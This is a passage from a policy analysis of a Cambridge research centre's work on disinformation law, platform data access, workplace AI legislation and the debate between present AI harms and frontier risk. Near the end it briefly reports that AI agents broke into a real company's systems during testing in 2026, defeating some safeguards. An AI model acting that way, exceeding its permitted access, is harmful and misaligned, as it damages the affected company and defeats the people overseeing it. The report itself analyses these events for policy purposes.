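A better version would treat accurate information as the asset and the fake as what harms it. The Act's definition of damage helps, because it includes contamination and loss of reliability. Suppose foreign agents hack a council's website and change the address of a polling station. Section 12 plausibly applies, because they have altered information. If they post the wrong address on Facebook instead, some voters may go to the wrong place, but the council's page is still correct. A prosecutor could argue that the post made election information as a whole less reliable, but on that reading almost any lie told for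 a foreign state could count as sabotage, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

Parliament probably did not intend this, because the same Act has a separate offence of foreign interference that deals with lies directly. It covers people who make a misrepresentation for a foreign power and intend to affect how others take part in an election, or are reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The government's examples in the *Explanatory Notes* (2023) support this reading. The sabotage examples are malware in a water treatment plant, an explosion on a gas pipeline and a contractor who skips nuclear safety procedures. The foreign interference examples include a troll farm and a man who spreads false information about a candidate. The notes are not law, but they show how the government understood the two offences.

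The offence of foreign interference covers many of the cheap fakes that worried the centre. A misrepresentation can be a false identity or true information presented misleadingly, such as a real photograph with a false caption. The person must know or intend that the material is misleading, so a voter who shares a fake in good faith commits no offence. The larger difficulty is that the staff of a troll farm abroad are unlikely ever to stand trial in Britain.

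Ministers have relied on this offence rather than on sabotage. Baroness Jones, then the minister for online safety, told the committee in March 2025 that the Online Safety Act would require social media companies to take down content that amounted to foreign interference. That July, the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (2025) wrote to Jarvis about political donations, China, candidates' safety and media literacy. The committee did not take up the sabotage argument or cite the centre. It shared the centre's concern about media literacy, but that recommendation is so common that it could have come from many other sources.

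### Online safety and platform data

In October 2021, while Parliament was examining the draft Online Safety Bill, the centre held a workshop with a parliamentary committee that 32 people attended. A workshop of that size can raise good questions with legislators, but on its own it is poor evidence of influence, because companies, charities and other academics were lobbying over the same bill, often for the same changes.

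The centre had a stronger case on access to data. Glenster and colleagues asked for enforceable rules that would give independent researchers safe access to social media companies' data. Without that access, outsiders cannot measure how far a disinformation campaign has spread or whether a warning label reduced its reach, and have to trust the companies' own figures. AI4TRUST's network analysis covered Telegram, YouTube and Bluesky, where researchers can collect public posts fairly easily. A study limited to such platforms may miss what happens on others.

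In 2025 the committee advised the government to monitor how foreign interference affects trust and participation, not just election results. This advice strengthens the case for researchers' access, although it did not mention it. Surveys can measure trust, but to link a fall in trust to a particular campaign, researchers would need to know who saw that campaign.

The Online Safety Act 2023 only required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to companies' data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave ministers the power to make companies provide that data, but left the details to later regulations. Even generous regulations would not give researchers access to fake audio shared on WhatsApp, because the company cannot read its users' encrypted messages and so has no content to hand over.

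### AI at work and a general AI law

In October 2023 the centre published a policy brief on generative AI by Glenster and Sam Gilbert. They argued that Britain lacked the computing power and capital to compete with American companies in building large models, and should concentrate on applying them. They recommended tax breaks for businesses that did so. They also wanted AI legislation, partly because they expected companies to hesitate to adopt technology they could not trust.

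Companies have since adopted generative AI quickly without such a law, which weakens the argument from trust. The case for accountability does not depend on the speed of adoption, because a worker who loses a job over a faulty score needs a remedy whether or not employers trust the software.

The Trades Union Congress published a draft bill on AI and employment in April 2024. Neff co-chaired the bill's advisory committee. The bill would have required employers to assess the risks of AI systems and consult workers before using the systems for important decisions. Workers could have demanded an explanation and a human review of such decisions. The bill would also have banned employers from using emotion recognition software to workers' detriment.

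Drafting a bill is useful because it makes campaigners decide who owes a duty to whom and what happens when somebody breaks it. But it does not show how much the duties would cost employers, or how often an explanation would help a worker overturn a bad decision. Trials with willing employers could measure both before Parliament made the duties compulsory.

Parliament has not passed the bill. The Employment Rights Act 2025, the Labour government's main reform of workers' rights, did not include the bill's duties on AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on decisions that software makes alone, though people can still ask for human review of significant ones. Britain still has no general AI law of the kind Glenster and Gilbert wanted. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions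 under consideration".

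## Public statements on present harms and frontier risk

The police audit and the survey of novelists both dealt with present harms, the damage AI systems already do through, for example, discrimination, surveillance, abuse or loss of work. Frontier risk is danger from the most capable AI models, up to catastrophe or human extinction. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy has published a great deal about present harms and very little about frontier risk. Its executive director, Gina Neff, spoke about both in autumn 2023, when the British government held an international summit on AI safety. She objected that the summit's agenda left out the policies people cared about, though she did not deny frontier risk.

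Present harms and frontier risks overlap, because "present" describes when a harm happens and "frontier" which models cause it. If a criminal uses the newest model to break into a hospital's computers, the damage is a present harm from a frontier model. People still treat the two as competing priorities, mostly because governments have limited time and money.

### Attention, money and law

In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a task force on the gravest dangers, and Byline Times (2023) asked what would be done about "the risks that are here right now". That November the government committed another £10 million to research on extreme risks while cutting public spending elsewhere, according to *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023), from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). But work on present harms also received public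 money, including the budget of Responsible AI UK, the consortium Neff helps to run.

In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute complained that the summit's focus had sidelined a large body of research on AI ethics and regulation. He said frontier AI should not become an excuse for leaving known harms unregulated. On cybersecurity, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that concentrating on the most advanced models may draw attention away from basic protections such as authentication and resilience to phishing.

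The conflict over law is more concrete, because a bill has to define which systems it covers. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) reports that more than 100 British parliamentarians have backed a call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and argues that specialised AI should be free to develop. A law limited to the most powerful systems would not help a job applicant whom a simple scoring program had marked down for age.

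### Neff at the Bletchley summit

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park. The UK government's first stated objective for it was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, called the result a substantive contribution to the governance of AI. Academics, companies and civil society groups met the same week at the AI Fringe in London, which had a wider agenda.

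A week before the summit, Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, wrote that AI safety "isn't just a challenge for the future" and that it went beyond technical questions. She was adding present problems to the idea of safety without removing future ones. After a speech by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, Neff described the threats from the most advanced systems as "not fully understood". She wanted better training in AI, stronger existing regulators and new legislation. She wrote that these were not on the summit's agenda, but "they are the policies that people care about". She cited no polling for this, and people can worry about their jobs and about extinction at the same time.

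On the summit's first day, Neff discussed AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery on BBC radio and chaired a Fringe session on work. She then told the broadcaster Andrew Marr that, for most people, the important questions were about the "here and now" of information, jobs and communities. She also thought that the summit did "important horizon scanning" and that no country could deal with AI alone.

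In the same diary entry she praised the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt for saying at the Fringe that frontier models were not conscious and would not become so. That offers little reassurance about frontier risk, because a model does not need to be conscious to help somebody design a weapon.

Neff was also concerned about who took part in these discussions. At one Fringe session, she heard Linda Bonyo, the founder of the Lawyers Hub, describe her journey into Britain and ask about the 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff was willing to deal with the companies that build frontier models, and her conversations that week included some at a party at Google DeepMind's headquarters and at a dinner co-hosted by the company's head of policy.

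Neff wrote in the diary that without meaningful regulation the risks of frontier models were "a burden on 'us'". The line follows a remark by another speaker on a panel about work, and she may have been summarising him rather than calling for regulation herself. The "us" seems to be the workers and firms left to adapt on their own, so the line is weak evidence of her views on catastrophe.

She also wrote to *The Times*, replying to a warning from William Hague, the former foreign secretary, that AI could foster extremism. According to the centre's *Letter in The Times* (2023), she called for a system-wide approach and for researchers to have access to platforms' data, a measure the centre also sought from Parliament. Without that access, she argued, regulators were asking companies to "mark their own homework". Her objection was to online platforms, but it also applies to a company that tests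 its own AI model for dangerous abilities.

These statements suggest that Neff accepts frontier risk as a subject for governments, wants more attention for present harms and rejects a definition of safety that covers only the future. She does not seem to have said how likely a catastrophe is. The centre's choice of subjects is weaker evidence of her views. Frontier risk was not among the three priorities in its 2024 report, and its work in 2025 was largely on copyright and disinformation. But a small team with expertise in work, media and law might well have chosen those subjects even if everyone on it feared extinction.

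### The argument for present harms first

The usual argument for putting present harms first is that researchers have documented them and can often name the victims, who tend to have little power to defend themselves, and that governments already have tools for dealing with these harms. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* also argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that extreme risks are possible, but puts urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. It also mentions evidence that AI progress had slowed, but later models did not support this.

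Neff makes many of the same points herself. She said that AI was already affecting work and increasing abuse imagery, and that its unevenly spread benefits could worsen inequality, and she wanted legislation. But she did not say that extinction was unlikely, and her argument does not depend on its being unlikely.

Other critics add that talk of extinction suits large companies. An essay in Undark argues that warning about a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from these companies than dealing with the immediate harms of AI. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports a similar charge from the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks such warnings divert attention from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Neff's summit diary and the centre's account of her letter do not make this accusation.

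Tennison, a guest at the centre's 2024 conference, argued in *The Technology and Democracy Conference* that people feel powerless when they hear that AI "might destroy humanity, or at least take our jobs". Her argument also applies to some warnings about present harms, including the centre's later finding that half of novelists expected AI to replace them.

A company's motive for giving a warning does not show that the warning is false. Many people who fear extinction also want rules that would be expensive for companies. The University of Oxford (2024) announced a paper by leading experts who saw "a very real chance" that unchecked AI could end in human extinction. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the paper called for strict government regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry.

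British policy since Bletchley also casts doubt on the idea that frontier risk crowds out other concerns. In 2025 the government moved away from AI safety and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). If frontier risk and present harms had been competing for the same attention, present harms should have gained. Instead Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. This is only one case, but it suggests that both concerns can lose to another priority, such as staying close to the United States.

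### The cost of waiting for evidence

The best reply to the argument from evidence is that extinction is irreversible, whereas police can delete an unlawful watchlist and a court can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest. Even a small probability of extinction therefore matters a great deal. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone means eight million expected deaths.

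That calculation shows why a lack of documented cases is a poor reason to ignore the danger. A rule that prioritises documented harms will always rank an unprecedented catastrophe last, however likely it becomes. But the calculation does not settle how to spend money, because nobody has a reliable figure for the probability or knows how far another million pounds would reduce it. Spending the money on a smaller harm can be the better choice if governments know how to prevent it.

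Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told ITPro Today in 2023 that governments should not wait until "the eve of AGI" (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) to discuss its risks. He has a commercial interest in the technology, but laws and testing bodies take years to set up. *Noema* argues that work on present problems will provide chances to reduce the larger risk along the way. That is plausible if dangerous abilities appear gradually and in public, but less so if a company develops them in private over a few months.

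The policy researcher Jess Whittlestone offered a different reply, telling TIME that there were sometimes trade-offs between addressing the two kinds of harm but also many common solutions. Testing could be one such solution. An inspector with a legal right to examine a model could check whether it shows racial bias and whether it helps people make weapons, though the two tests need different experts.

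Liability rules are less effective against the worst risks. The threat of damages may make an employer more careful with recruitment software, and an AI company more careful about cyberattacks. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, and no lawsuit could follow human extinction. Frontier risk therefore needs checks before release, though compensation afterwards can address much of the ordinary harm.

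### Cambridge's existential-risk researchers

Two other Cambridge centres might seem to be on the opposite side. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats to humanity as a whole, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence concentrates on AI. In November 2023 both joined the Centre for Human-Inspired AI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The Minderoo Centre was not part of the merger.

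The new institute's work does not fall neatly under either present harms or frontier risk. According to Electronic Specifier's *Cambridge University's new Institute for Technology and Humanity*, its historians, philosophers, computer scientists and robotics experts had worked on the governance of nuclear weapons, the effect of volcanoes on communications and toolkits for ethical AI. They also planned to research misuses of generative AI, which the Minderoo centre studies as well.

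Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI at the Leverhulme centre, reviewed the summit in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start*. He welcomed the agreement of 28 governments that frontier risks needed addressing, but wrote that extreme risks "must not distract from existing challenges" such as bias, hate speech and misinformation. Neff had been making a similar point all week.

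He went further than Neff on frontier regulation. He wanted regulators to have the power to intervene at every stage of an AI system's development, as they can with new medicines, whereas she emphasised skills and the capacity of existing regulators. As evidence, he had worked with colleagues to compare the six biggest AI companies with a 42-point government outline of good safety practice, and none met every standard. This comparison resembles the centre's police audit, except that the government had written the standards.

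Outside scrutiny of AI training data was one of the practices that no company met. The Minderoo centre later asked for the sources of training data to be disclosed to protect authors, so researchers worried about extinction and those worried about copyright both wanted the same records opened.

Neff's team and the two centres seem to have had no public disagreement and no major joint project. Their clearest link is ai@cam, the university's AI initiative, which co-published the Minderoo centre's 2023 brief on generative AI and has close ties to the new institute.

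### The division in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, considers misuse, malfunctions and harm to society as a whole together. More than 100 authors led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wrote the report, and over 30 countries and organisations backed it, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026). Grouping dangers by how they arise makes more sense than grouping them by when they are expected to occur. A fraudster who clones a voice and a terrorist who asks for help with a weapon are both misusing AI, and a government may need to restrict access in both cases.

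In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company's systems during testing. This was a present harm to the company and a small example of the loss of control that people worried about frontier risk had predicted. It weakens the claim in *Undark* that there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could escape containment, although these agents defeated only some safeguards.

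The centre does not appear to have responded to the break-in. Neff came closest in September, after Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Two days later, Responsible AI UK published a post by Aled Lloyd Owen, with contributions from Neff and two others, whose title described the refusal as "the end of the road for mutual collaboration on frontier AI assessment". Although Neff was not the lead author and the consortium does not speak for the centre, the post is the clearest sign that she now treats the testing of frontier models as a question of AI accountability.

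*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. It depends on their goodwill, so a company can still choose to be the only judge of its own models. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, played down the problem in a written answer on 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He said that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the most capable models before release. He did not mention a legal duty to cooperate.

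The centre's funder, the Minderoo Foundation, is unlikely to be the reason the centre has been silent on the break-in. If anything, the foundation's interests give the centre a reason to say more about frontier risk. The foundation employs a head of existential threats, and in May 2026 it brought ministers and experts together in Canberra to discuss AI. Its *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* covers privacy law, platforms' duties to their users and a better-resourced AI safety institute as parts of one programme.
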